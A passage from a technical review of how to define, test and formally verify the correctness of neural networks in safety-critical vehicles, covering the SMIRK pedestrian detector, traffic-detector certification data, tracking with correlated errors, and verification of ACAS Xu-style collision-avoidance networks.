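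When the output is a physical quantity, engineers can call it correct if it lies within a set tolerance of the true value. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies this definition to SMIRK, an open-source system that finds pedestrians in camera images and brakes the car. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, which supplies the true positions. The team required it to place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position. In the final test, the median error was 1.0 cm and the largest was 12.8 cm.

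A small average error does not rule out large individual errors. If 99 cross-track estimates are wrong by 0.1 metres and one is wrong by 5 metres, the average error is only about 0.15 metres. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, proposes an "exceedance rate", the share of outputs that fall beyond a set threshold. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, the dangerous estimate in this example shows up as an exceedance rate of 1%.

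Outside a simulator, the engineer needs an instrument that is clearly more accurate than the network, at least during trials. A tolerance also applies only to outputs the network produces; SMIRK's position errors, for example, leave out every pedestrian the network failed to detect.

No instrument can measure whether a shape in a picture is an aircraft, so people look at the picture, draw a box around the object and name it. The network's box counts as correct if it has the right name and overlaps the person's box sufficiently. The usual measure is intersection over union:

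$$IoU = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

Two bounding boxes of the same size have an intersection over union of 0.5 when one is shifted sideways by a third of its width. SMIRK's developers chose 0.5 as their threshold, although their ground-truth boxes came from the simulator rather than from human annotators.

Cima and colleagues expect human labels to differ slightly when one image is labelled repeatedly. The overlap threshold also has little to do with danger. In one SMIRK image, what was probably a single pixel of the pedestrian made the ground-truth box much larger. The network's smaller box had an overlap score of 0.3, so the team had to count it as a false positive. Braking would still have been right if the pedestrian had been in the car's path.

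The fourth definition is only a partial one, made up of rules that any correct output must satisfy, such as having a plausible size or not jumping suddenly between images. SMIRK's rule engine, for example, rejects pedestrians who appear to be flying. Other rules compare several outputs. Borg and colleagues describe DeepTest, which alters driving images and checks whether a network's outputs still relate to each other as they should. They also describe DeepXplore, which searches for images on which similar driving networks disagree. If two networks disagree, at least one is wrong, but networks with similar training can also make the same error.

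A plausible output can still be false. If TaxiNet's estimate drifted slowly away from the true position, it could pass every check on its size and on sudden jumps while the aircraft left the centreline. Hand-written rules can also be wrong, and Jin and colleagues list ambiguity, excessive breadth and mistakes in edge cases as common faults. Partial rules are still useful because a runtime monitor can check them in service.

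One product may need several of these definitions of correct output. SMIRK uses a tolerance for the pedestrian's position, an overlap score for the detection and a rule engine for plausibility. A good result under one definition does not imply a good result under the others.

### From operating conditions to network inputs

Engineers define the evaluated input range by turning a description of the operation, such as "daytime flight in good visibility", into measurable parameters. For their traffic detector, Cima and colleagues allow flights from one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset, at least 300 feet above the ground. The aircraft may pitch by up to 30 degrees and roll by up to 60 degrees either way. Ordinary instruments measure all of these, so the system can check them in flight.

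The network receives image data rather than any of these parameters. Conventional software cuts the camera image into squares of 512 by 512 pixels and passes each square to the network as 786,432 numbers. The engineers therefore have to work out which squares can occur on permitted flights.

This is easy for a network with a few numerical inputs. Jin and colleagues write a specification as a range for each input and a range for the output:

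$$x \in \prod_{p=1}^{n}[l_p, u_p] \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) \in [y_{min}, y_{max}]$$

Here $N$ is the network, and $l_p$ and $u_p$ are the lowest and highest permitted values of input $p$. A specification for an altitude network might require a recommended altitude between 33,000 and 37,000 feet when the weight is 60 to 70 tonnes and the headwind is below 20 knots. The input ranges form a box with one dimension per input. Checking whether a set of input values lies in the box takes two comparisons per value.

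Experts who write such boxes by hand tend to leave large parts of the input space without a rule. AutoSpec generates the boxes from labelled data. It trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the inputs at the value that best separates different outputs. Each branch ends in a box, and AutoSpec sets the permitted output range from the data points inside it. Jin and colleagues measure how many data points the boxes cover and how many of the covered points have outputs within the permitted range. AutoSpec beat human-written specifications by up to 53% on a combined score.

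Broad boxes cover more inputs but admit more wrong outputs, while very small boxes may not hold for new data. AutoSpec's accuracy guarantee can conceal wrong outputs because it divides the number of errors inside a box by the number of points in the whole dataset. A box that contained 1% of the data and had the wrong output for every point in it would still be 99% accurate by this measure. A certifier would want the error rate among the inputs that fall inside the box.

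The same approach fails for photographs. Any pixel in a picture of the sky may be dark or bright, depending on clouds, sun and aircraft. If an engineer allows each pixel that full range, the box of allowed inputs contains every possible picture, including those that don't show the sky. Realistic images occupy a tiny part of the box, and nobody knows how to specify the boundaries of that part.

Engineers can instead set limits on summary measures of the image. Cima and colleagues suggest brightness, contrast and entropy (how varied the pixel values are). They recommend computing these for parts of the image as well, because glare may hide an aircraft even when the whole image looks normal. Correcting the brightness afterwards does not solve the problem, because a brightened dark image may still lack the detail of a properly exposed one.

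An image can satisfy all the limits that define the input range and still be unlike anything in the training data. Limits on brightness and contrast, for example, would not have excluded the traffic cone that one of Daedalean's networks mistook for a helicopter. The developers had trained the network on pictures of a Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a part with a similar triangular shape.

A narrow input range makes it much easier to collect evidence. SMIRK is meant only for rural single-lane roads with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even so, the team needed 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures, or 4,928 in total, to cover different speeds, directions and distances. Covering four kinds of weather at three times of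 day would have raised the total to 59,136.

The range also changes the measured performance of the same network. On the final test data, SMIRK's detector missed 210 of 152,186 pedestrian images within 80 metres, or 0.14%. At all distances, it missed 4,255 of 202,712, or 2.1%. The 80-metre limit is reasonable because SMIRK acts when a collision is less than four seconds away, and a car at 70 km/h travels 78 metres in that time. But a pedestrian running towards the car at the permitted 15 km/h would be four seconds from a collision at 94 metres, outside the range of the accuracy requirement.

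A narrow input range excludes conditions that occur in use. SMIRK's evidence, for example, does not apply at dusk, in a town or when two people cross together. Drivers have no basis for expecting help in those conditions, and a manufacturer that switches the system off in them sells a less useful product.

### The certification dataset

Once the input range is settled, the applicant needs test data that represent it. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), who worked at the American aviation company Xwing, call this the certification dataset in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*. Their example is an airborne traffic detector. The dataset is meant to support the inference that a network that performs acceptably on these images will do so throughout its operating conditions.

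For that inference to hold, the dataset has to contain examples from the whole input range, including its edges. Gariel and colleagues ask the applicant to list all the external conditions the system may encounter, such as location, weather, time of day and the type of the other aircraft, and how often it should encounter each. Combinations also matter, because if all the pictures with aircraft come from the morning and all the empty ones from the afternoon, a network could score perfectly by recognising the time of day.

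The paper also calls for data in roughly their real proportions, which conflicts with testing the edges of the input range thoroughly. Suppose a detector misses 20% of aircraft against a low sun and 1% otherwise, and that 2% of encounters involve a low sun. Its overall miss rate is 1.4% in service, but 10.5% on a dataset where half the pictures have a low sun. A dataset with real proportions gives the right average but may contain too few low-sun pictures to measure their miss rate reliably. The applicant can collect extra pictures of the rare condition, report its miss rate separately, and calculate the overall rate by weighting each group by how often it occurs in service.

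Gariel and colleagues recommend separate limits for particular situations. They would permit poorer performance in rare and less dangerous conditions, but the network should do well when another aircraft is very close or visibility is good. They argue that no single statistic fully describes performance, so the applicant should set limits on missed aircraft, false detections and the accuracy of each bounding box.

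The certification data must also be independent of the data the developers used. Ideally, another organisation collects the certification data. At a minimum, Gariel and colleagues require separate flights and a way to verify that no certification image was used in training. Separate images from the same flight are not enough, because two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the test partly measures what the network has memorised.

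The requirement also applies to other choices developers make from data. AutoSpec calculates each box's accuracy guarantee from the same data it used to draw the box. The boxes fit those data by design, so their measured accuracy is probably too high. Jin and colleagues do keep separate data for their overall evaluation.

Developers will keep collecting images as they discover weaknesses. Gariel and colleagues therefore want every dataset to have a version number and a record of each image's source and labels. Without that record, nobody could show years later that the certification images had not been used for training.

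### Frame-level, sequence-level and dataset-level indicators

A frame-level indicator scores one output, for example by recording whether the network missed a pedestrian in an image. Averaging these scores over a collection of images gives a dataset-level indicator, such as a miss rate of 7%. A sequence-level indicator also depends on the order of the images.

For example, SMIRK requires that, in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network miss a pedestrian in at most one. The camera takes ten images a second, so five images cover half a second, during which a car at 70 km/h travels almost 10 metres. A single miss delays braking by a tenth of a second, but several in a row could use up much of the stopping distance.

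To measure this, an engineer moves a five-image window along the recording one image at a time and counts the windows with more than one miss. The count requires only the frame-level scores. It cannot be calculated from the dataset-level average, which does not preserve the order of the misses. For example, two recordings of 1,000 images may each contain 70 misses, but the misses could be scattered in one and form a single seven-second gap in the other.

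If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next no more likely, the calculation is simple. With a miss rate of $p$ per image, the probability of more than one miss in five images is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^5 - 5p(1-p)^4$$

The second term is the probability of no misses and the third is the probability of exactly one. For $p = 0.07$, this gives 1 − 0.696 − 0.262 = 0.042, so 4.2% of windows contain more than one miss. To bring that down to 1%, the network would need a miss rate of about 3.3% per image.

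SMIRK's requirements are not equally strict. One requires 93% accuracy within 80 metres, which allows a 7% miss rate. A network that only just met this requirement would fail the five-image requirement by a factor of four, even if its errors were independent.

Consecutive images of the same person are very similar, so misses are unlikely to be independent. At the opposite extreme, the network either misses the pedestrian in all five images of a window or detects the pedestrian in all five. The share of windows with more than one miss then equals the miss rate, 7%. The share rises to 17.5% if the misses are concentrated in long stretches where the network fails on two images in every five, because each affected window then contains only two misses.

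| Pattern of misses | Windows with more than one miss, at a 7% miss rate | Highest miss rate that meets a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| All five images in a window fail together | 7% | 1% |
| Long stretches in which two of every five images fail | 17.5% | 0.4% |

If an applicant reports only a miss rate, the sequence-level figure is therefore uncertain by a factor of about four. Measuring the windows directly removes this uncertainty, but this requires test images from continuous recordings. Unrelated photographs contain no sequences, so they can support only frame-level or dataset-level claims.

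### SMIRK's results

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an out-of-distribution supervisor examines that part of the image, and the rule engine checks whether the detection is plausible. If its confidence is then high enough, SMIRK brakes as hard as possible.

SMIRK's supervisor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image, in this case to 1,024 numbers, and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder was trained on pedestrians, it should rebuild a pedestrian well and a traffic cone badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, the supervisor rejects the detection. The team switched the supervisor off for objects closer than 10 metres, where it could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people.

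The team added the supervisor to prevent "ghost braking", in which the car brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. They judged that a driver could brake if SMIRK missed a pedestrian but could not counteract a false emergency stop. The supervisor checks only objects that the network has classified as pedestrians, so it cannot find pedestrians the network missed, and it adds a miss whenever it rejects a real one.

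Borg and colleagues used eight human figures and five simple shapes, with different figures for different stages. The developers trained the network on images of two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, with some images of a cylinder as a counterexample. The final verification used 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran this test.

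This is good independence in one respect, because the network had never seen these people. The data are otherwise very similar, because all the images come from one simulated environment in which little changes apart from the clouds. According to the paper, this lack of variety particularly weakens the tests on things that are not pedestrians, since nothing appears in the scene unless someone has put it there.

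| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image windows with more than one miss, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but with the supervisor it fails the five-image requirement as written. That requirement allows 1% of windows to contain more than one miss, and SMIRK scored 2.3%. It passed because the test results use a limit of 3%. Borg and colleagues do not explain the difference.

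Without the supervisor, the network easily meets the original 1% limit but produces twice the permitted number of false positives. Neither version meets all four original limits. The supervisor solved the problem the team built it to solve, but it caused another that is barely visible in the average miss rate.

Some of the other figures also need correction, though the corrections do not change whether SMIRK passes. The team divided the number of identified pedestrians by the total number of images, including those that contained only cubes or pyramids. Dividing by the number of images that contain pedestrians raises the two results in the first row to 99.9% and 98.0%. In the detailed results with the supervisor, the paper gives the share of pedestrians detected within 80 metres as 99.05%, but its counts give 98.05%. It also lists 2,972 misses within 50 metres in one place and 2,927 in another,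 and only 2,927 agrees with the other counts.

The counts also show a more serious problem, which the paper does not discuss. The supervisor added 2,762 misses in the final test, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of them involved the construction worker. The three figures appeared in the same scenarios, so each should account for about 29,000 of the close-range pedestrian images. On that estimate, the supervisor made SMIRK miss about 9% of the close-range images of the construction worker, which is above the 7% limit, although the average over all three figures was only 3.2%.

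The likely reason is that nobody in the training data wore work clothes. In an earlier internal test with a man and a woman in ordinary clothes, the supervisor added only about 20 misses. In the final test, Borg and colleagues checked one group separately. They chose children, who seemed the most difficult, and found that SMIRK met the limits for them.

The five-image results suggest that the misses came in runs. With the supervisor, SMIRK missed 1.95% of the pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, 0.37% of five-image windows would contain more than one, but the measured share was 2.3%, about six times as high. This share was also higher than the miss rate, which can happen when runs are short, because many of the windows counted then extend past the ends of a run. The effect was stronger for the network alone, where independent misses would have affected about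 0.002% of windows and the measured share was 0.13%.

SMIRK's design could make such runs longer, because once the supervisor rejects an object, the system continues to treat it as an anomaly whatever later images show. This is sensible for a traffic cone, but if the object is a pedestrian, one wrong rejection would prevent braking for the rest of the encounter. An indicator that counted the encounters in which SMIRK never braked would measure this danger better than a share of images or windows.

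The team came closest to such an indicator in its tests of the complete system. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time, as soon as the radar reported a collision less than four seconds away. Four encounters involved the construction worker, and SMIRK braked again when the team repeated all of them with small random changes. Eight successful runs with the worker are too few to rule out a fault that affects 9% of close images.

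Two of the 25 encounters still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second. In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16.00 to 15.99 metres per second. Full braking over most of that distance should have slowed the car much more, so it probably began very late. The team measured the delay from the radar's warning and found it was zero, but this indicator does not include any delay in the warning itself.

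### Tracking and correlated errors

SMIRK can act on a single image. An aircraft's traffic detector usually combines detections from many images first, which changes the output that engineers have to verify. In the system that Cima and colleagues describe, the neural network examines each image separately and has no memory. Conventional software, the tracker, then joins its detections into tracks, each of which should correspond to one aircraft:

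1. If a detection does not match any existing track, the tracker starts a tentative track. The pilot does not see it yet.
2. If further detections match the tentative track, the tracker confirms it and includes it in the output.
3. The tracker uses each later matching detection to update the track.
4. If the network misses the aircraft in some images, the tracker extrapolates its position from its earlier movement.
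5. If no matching detections arrive for long enough, the tracker deletes the track.

The system sends out the current tracks at a fixed rate, for example once a second. Each track includes the other aircraft's position, its type, the time to collision, and whether the position is measured or extrapolated. The last item is important for any performance indicator because an extrapolated position may look as precise as a measured one, but it will be wrong if the other aircraft has started to turn.

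A correct output is now one unique track for each aircraft throughout its time in view. The network can miss an aircraft in one image out of five and still meet this definition. The system may fail even when the network detects two crossing aircraft in every image, because the tracker can attach the detections to the wrong tracks. Engineers therefore need sequence-level indicators such as the time until the first confirmed track, the number of lost tracks and the number of tracks that match no real aircraft.

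These indicators cannot be calculated from the network's error rate alone, because they also depend on how errors are correlated between images. Suppose that a tracker deletes a track after five misses in a row, and that the network misses an aircraft in 7% of images. If the misses are independent, the probability that the network misses the aircraft in all five of a given set of images is $0.07^5$, or about 1.7 in a million. If the network misses either all five or none, the probability is 7%, which is about 40,000 times higher, although the miss rate is the same.

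The same calculation applies to false tracks. If a tracker required three detections to confirm a track, random false detections in 1% of images would rarely confirm one. But a network that mistakes a traffic cone for a helicopter in one image will probably do so in the next, and the tracker will confirm the cone as an aircraft.

Cima and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Some are isolated, and changing a single pixel might correct them. The next image is then no more likely than usual to produce an error, and a tracker handles these errors well. Others occur because the training data contained too few examples of a situation, or because the situation is difficult in itself. The aircraft may stay in that situation for many seconds, during which each new image is likely to produce another error.

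Correlation also affects numerical estimates, such as the position of another aircraft or TaxiNet's cross-track error. A filter reduces random error by combining successive estimates. In the simplest case it takes the average of $n$ estimates. If each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average is

$$\sigma_{avg} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

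If a filter combines five estimates that each have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the filtered estimate has a standard deviation of 0.45 metres when the errors are independent. When the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is 0.92 metres, so filtering reduces the error only slightly. A filter designed for independent errors would still report 0.45 metres, and any later system that relied on this figure would underestimate the error.

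A constant error is worse because averaging does not reduce it. Standard filters assume that errors average out to zero and that errors at different times are uncorrelated. The learning assurance evidence that EASA asks for establishes neither, since it limits only the average size of the error over all conditions. Cima and colleagues recommend measuring the average error separately in different parts of the input range. If the error is systematic in one part, the developers should correct the training data or, if they cannot, protect the aircraft there another way.

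Choosing how to divide the results is difficult. Borg and colleagues divided theirs by distance, walking speed, sex and age, and the division by sex happened to isolate the construction worker. With more men in the test data, the same division might have hidden him. Continuous recordings help because a long run of errors shows where to look, even if nobody thought of the cause in advance.

How strict the claim must be depends on who uses the tracks. Cima and colleagues consider a detector that stops working without warning while another aircraft is on a collision course. They class this failure as hazardous if the system only advises a pilot, who may still see the other aircraft, and as catastrophic if the system guides an autonomous aircraft. The failure rates allowed for either class are far too low to confirm by counting windows in a test set, so an applicant would have to combine measured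 error rates with an analysis of the tracker. EASA and Daedalean carried out such an analysis but removed it from the published report for confidentiality. Outsiders therefore cannot check how strongly the errors of a real traffic detector are correlated, or how much protection its tracker provides.

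## Mathematical proof over an input range

For some networks, engineers can prove that the output is acceptable for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried, instead of counting errors. This is formal verification, and the program that searches for the proof is a verifier.

An engineer gives the verifier a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$. The verifier then tries to establish

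$$\forall x \in X:\; f(x) \in Y$$

which means that for every input in $X$, the output lies in $Y$. It can answer "true", "false" or "unknown". With "false" it normally supplies a counterexample, an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. "Unknown" often means that the verifier ran out of time.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Soundness matters more to a certifier because an unsound verifier can approve a dangerous network, while an incomplete one only fails to prove some true properties.

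### A network with two neurons

Most verifiers are built around the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. Consider a toy network that turns an aircraft's sideways offset $x$, in metres, into a steering command $y$:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x + 0.5), \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \quad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The command rises from 0 to 1 as the offset goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and stays constant outside that range. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that $y$ never exceeds 1.2 when $x$ is between −1 and 1.

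The cheapest method is interval propagation, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one operation at a time:

1. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, $x + 0.5$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and $x - 0.5$ lies between −1.5 and 0.5.
2. ReLU removes the negative parts, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1.5, and $h_2$ between 0 and 0.5.
3. The highest possible $y$ is the highest $h_1$ minus the lowest $h_2$, or 1.5. The lowest is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

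The true range of $y$ is 0 to 1, so the requirement holds. But the verifier has only shown that $y$ is at most 1.5, so it must return "unknown". The bounds are loose because the method ignores that both neurons receive the same $x$. When $h_1$ reaches 1.5, $x$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0.5, but the calculation combines $h_1 = 1.5$ with $h_2 = 0$. In a deeper network, the method calculates each layer's bounds from the loose bounds of the layer before, which usually makes them looser.

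The verifier can tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into cases according to whether each neuron is on (positive) or off (zero). Within each case, the network is a linear formula.

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to −0.5 | 0 |
| On | Off | −0.5 to 0.5 | $x + 0.5$, so 0 to 1 |
| On | On | 0.5 to 1 | $(x + 0.5) - (x - 0.5) = 1$ |
| Off | On | None | Impossible |

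The output does not exceed 1 in any case, which proves the requirement. Two neurons give four cases and $n$ neurons give $2^n$, so a network with 300 neurons has about $2 \times 10^{90}$ cases. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Practical verifiers examine only a small fraction of the cases. Many neurons stay on or stay off for every input in $X$, so they need no splitting. Verifiers usually use branch and bound, in which they first try a bound that is quick to compute, split the problem only if that bound fails, and repeat this on each part. They can also bound each neuron with linear formulas instead of plain intervals, which preserves some of the relationship between neurons. A smaller $X$ leaves fewer neurons undecided, so proofs take far less computation for tiny input ranges than for large ones.

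### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The best-known proofs about neural networks concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to new situations with stated probabilities. They used this model to compute a score for every advisory in every situation and stored the scores in a table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

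The ACAS Xu table is too big for the aircraft's computer memory. It takes more than 2 GB even after a reduction by a factor of about 180, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR). The system would need at least 4 GiB of memory, but a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table's scores. Each has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, so all 45 fit in about 2.3 MB at four bytes per parameter.

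Katz and colleagues built the verifier Reluplex in 2017 and applied it to these networks. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It allows a neuron's values to violate the ReLU rule temporarily, corrects violations one at a time, and considers separate "on" and "off" cases for a neuron only when repeated corrections fail.

The team wrote ten properties for the networks. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. A property like this covers every encounter in a continuous region, which no finite number of simulations can do.

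Some of these proofs took days, and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest for verifiers that still includes these networks. Four of the properties are tested on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The contest now allows 116 seconds for each of the resulting 186 problems.

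Even proving all ten properties would leave most of the system's behaviour unspecified. A network could satisfy them all and still advise a weak left turn where the table advises a strong right turn. Christensen and colleagues note that researchers have proved selected properties of this kind, but not that a network agrees with the table everywhere.

### What verifiers can solve now

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported eight teams, while the 2026 results list 13 tools. The 2026 main track contained 3,373 problems in 24 groups.

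The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the problems (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs mostly on graphics processors. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that looks for counterexamples and then calculates bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

A manufacturer should not expect a 94% success rate on its own network. The people who submit the problems choose the networks, input ranges and time limits, and the input ranges for images are usually tiny. In one group, each pixel may change by only 1/255 of its full range. In another, a robot's indoor camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The largest network in the contest has 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 problems that use it vary only a single pixel.

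Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this lowers its accuracy. Kaulen trained such networks to classify small photographs into ten categories. One classified 83.5% of the test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier could also prove that the classification stayed correct when every pixel changed by up to 2/255. For another 6.6%, it timed out after 1,000 seconds. A similar network, trained for changes of up to 8/255, classified only 57.2% of the images correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

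Properties are easier to write when the inputs are sensor readings. Collins Aerospace contributed three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component. The properties specified for them include monotonicity, meaning that the estimate may move in only one direction as certain readings increase, and if-then rules that require the estimate to lie in a given range when the readings lie in given ranges. An engineer who knows the component can judge whether such rules are sensible, which is much harder with a rule about pixels.

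Verifiers can themselves have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-place tool gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues include some problems with known answers to expose such errors. In the longer term, they want each verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. A certifier would then need to trust only the checker, which could be much smaller than the verifier.

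### From proof to a check in flight

When a verifier cannot prove that a network is right in some region, the designer at least knows where the network may be wrong. Damour and colleagues used this in 2021 to build a hybrid version of ACAS Xu, which Christensen and colleagues describe. It works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the inputs into boxes, using the values in the original table as boundaries.
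2. For each box, a verifier tries to prove that the network's advisories are consistent with the table throughout the box. The team ran a fast tool called DeepPoly first and used Reluplex and another verifier, Planet, on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided.
3. The engineers store the table entries for every box without a proof. This small extract from the table is the safety net.
4. In flight, a check module tests whether the current situation lies in a stored box. If it does, the system uses the table entry. Otherwise it uses the network.

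The check module is a runtime monitor, and the stored table is its fallback. The monitor does not need a proxy for correctness because the engineers had the right answers in advance and could work out exactly where it should select the table. False alarms are harmless because the table also gives the right advisory.

The team tested the design on a small part of the problem, with one time to closest approach and one fixed speed for each aircraft, which gave 304,000 boxes. The network agreed with the table in 95.4% and 95.8% of cases in the two best versions. The stored extracts took up 162 kB and 39 kB, but the networks took up about 122 MB and 218 MB. The team did not publish the details needed to repeat the work.

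Christensen and colleagues have published a complete version, with code, for two simplified open-source systems. HCAS advises turns, like ACAS Xu, and VCAS advises climbs and descents, like ACAS Xa, the planned replacement for the collision-avoidance system in today's airliners. The team ran every point in the tables through the networks instead of proving agreement over boxes, and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong.

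| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Share of points where the networks are right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

HCAS has one network for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. Each network receives the distance to the intruder, its bearing and its relative heading. The grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings, for a total of 53,792 points.

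The networks were meant to memorise a finite, known table, so the team trained them on every grid point and kept no separate test data, which would normally be a serious mistake. A badly trained network would need more stored corrections, but the combined system would still give the right advisory at every grid point.

Both systems are fast enough for collision avoidance, where advisories update about once a second. On a workstation processor, computing an advisory took about 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS.

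The savings in memory are less convincing. The paper compares the totals with the 4 GiB that ACAS Xu needs, but the HCAS and VCAS tables are much smaller. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points, so a plain list with one byte for the advisory at each point would take 2.05 MiB, less than half the size of the networks and corrections. For VCAS, the list would take 34.8 MiB instead of 222.83 MiB. The team estimates that a more compact format would shrink VCAS to about 20 MiB, but nine possible advisories need only four bits each, which would reduce the plain list to 17.4 MiB. The two examples show that the method produces the right advisories at the grid points, but not that it takes less memory than storing the advisories directly.

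### The argument for EASA's objectives

LM-04 requires a bound on the generalisation gap, and Christensen and colleagues argue that their gap is exactly zero. The grid contains every valid input, they have checked all of them, and the stored corrections remove every error.

For LM-10, the team tested the required agreement with the table at every grid point. The team claims that the same sweep also meets the objectives on stability and robustness, and that a simple range check can detect inputs outside the ODD. EASA's newer draft, Proposed Issue 03, keeps LM-10 almost word for word but splits LM-04 into a bound stated before training and a check afterwards. The team claims that the sweep satisfies the check.

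If an authority accepts the grid as the full set of inputs, the argument is sound and much stronger than any result from a sample of test data. In flight, however, an aircraft also passes through states between the grid points, which the argument does not cover.

### Testing the claim of "100% correct" outputs

The paper claims outputs that are 100% correct across the discretised ODD, meaning at the grid points. In flight, the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid value before it selects an advisory. Grid bearings in HCAS are nine degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 15,000 feet away, that is a sideways shift of almost 1,200 feet. The grid has no times to closest approach between 40 and 60 seconds, so the system treats an encounter 51 seconds away as if it were 60 seconds away.

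The original tables do not round in this way. They interpolate, which means that they blend the scores of neighbouring grid points. Suppose that "clear of conflict" scores 10 at point A and 2 at the neighbouring point B, while "turn left" scores 4 at A and 13 at B. The aircraft is 40% of the way from A to B:

- Rounding selects point A, where "clear of conflict" has the higher score.
- Interpolation gives "clear of conflict" 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and "turn left" 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 13 = 7.6, so the system advises a left turn.

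The new system could therefore give no warning where the original would command a turn, even though both agree at A and B. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that rounding departs from the original design, and they leave proofs between grid points to future work. They do not measure how often the two methods would disagree in flight. Damour's boxes avoid this problem because each proof covers every point inside a box, but that study was limited to a much narrower range of encounters.

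The size of the full standard is another obstacle. HCAS fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, whereas the full standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. The team estimates that the full standard would have about 1.2 billion states for each ACAS Xu network, over 20,000 times as many as in HCAS. For ACAS Xa, it estimates about 130 million states, 32 times as many as in VCAS.

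Checking 1.2 billion states is feasible, since it would take less than seven hours at 20 microseconds each. Storing the corrections could be harder. If each network were still wrong on 0.35% of its states, it would need 4.2 million corrections. At the 13 bytes per correction that the team proposes for a compact version of HCAS, 40 networks would need about 2.2 GB, far more than the 512 MB in the flight management computer. The real error rate could be higher or lower, and Christensen and colleagues warn against treating their sizes as estimates for a certified product.

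Finally, the table itself may be wrong, because its scores depend on a model of how aircraft move and respond to advisories. The DLR team also assumes that every aircraft broadcasts its position by radio. If the model is wrong, or an intruder's transmitter fails, the system can give bad advice even when it reproduces the table perfectly. Other researchers have proved that following the HCAS and VCAS advisories avoids a collision, but these proofs also rely on a model of the aircraft's motion.

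### Tiler and images from a known scene

No table lists the right answer for every photograph. Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, worked around this for a simple artificial scene. Their network takes a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale image of a road and estimates the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle, much as TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position on a runway.

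The scene consists of a flat road with a centreline and two side lines, under a plain sky. Because its geometry and brightness are known exactly, a formula gives the image for any camera position. The camera can be up to about two metres from the centreline and turn up to 60 degrees either way. The method, Tiler, has five steps:

1. Divide the possible camera positions into small rectangles, or tiles.
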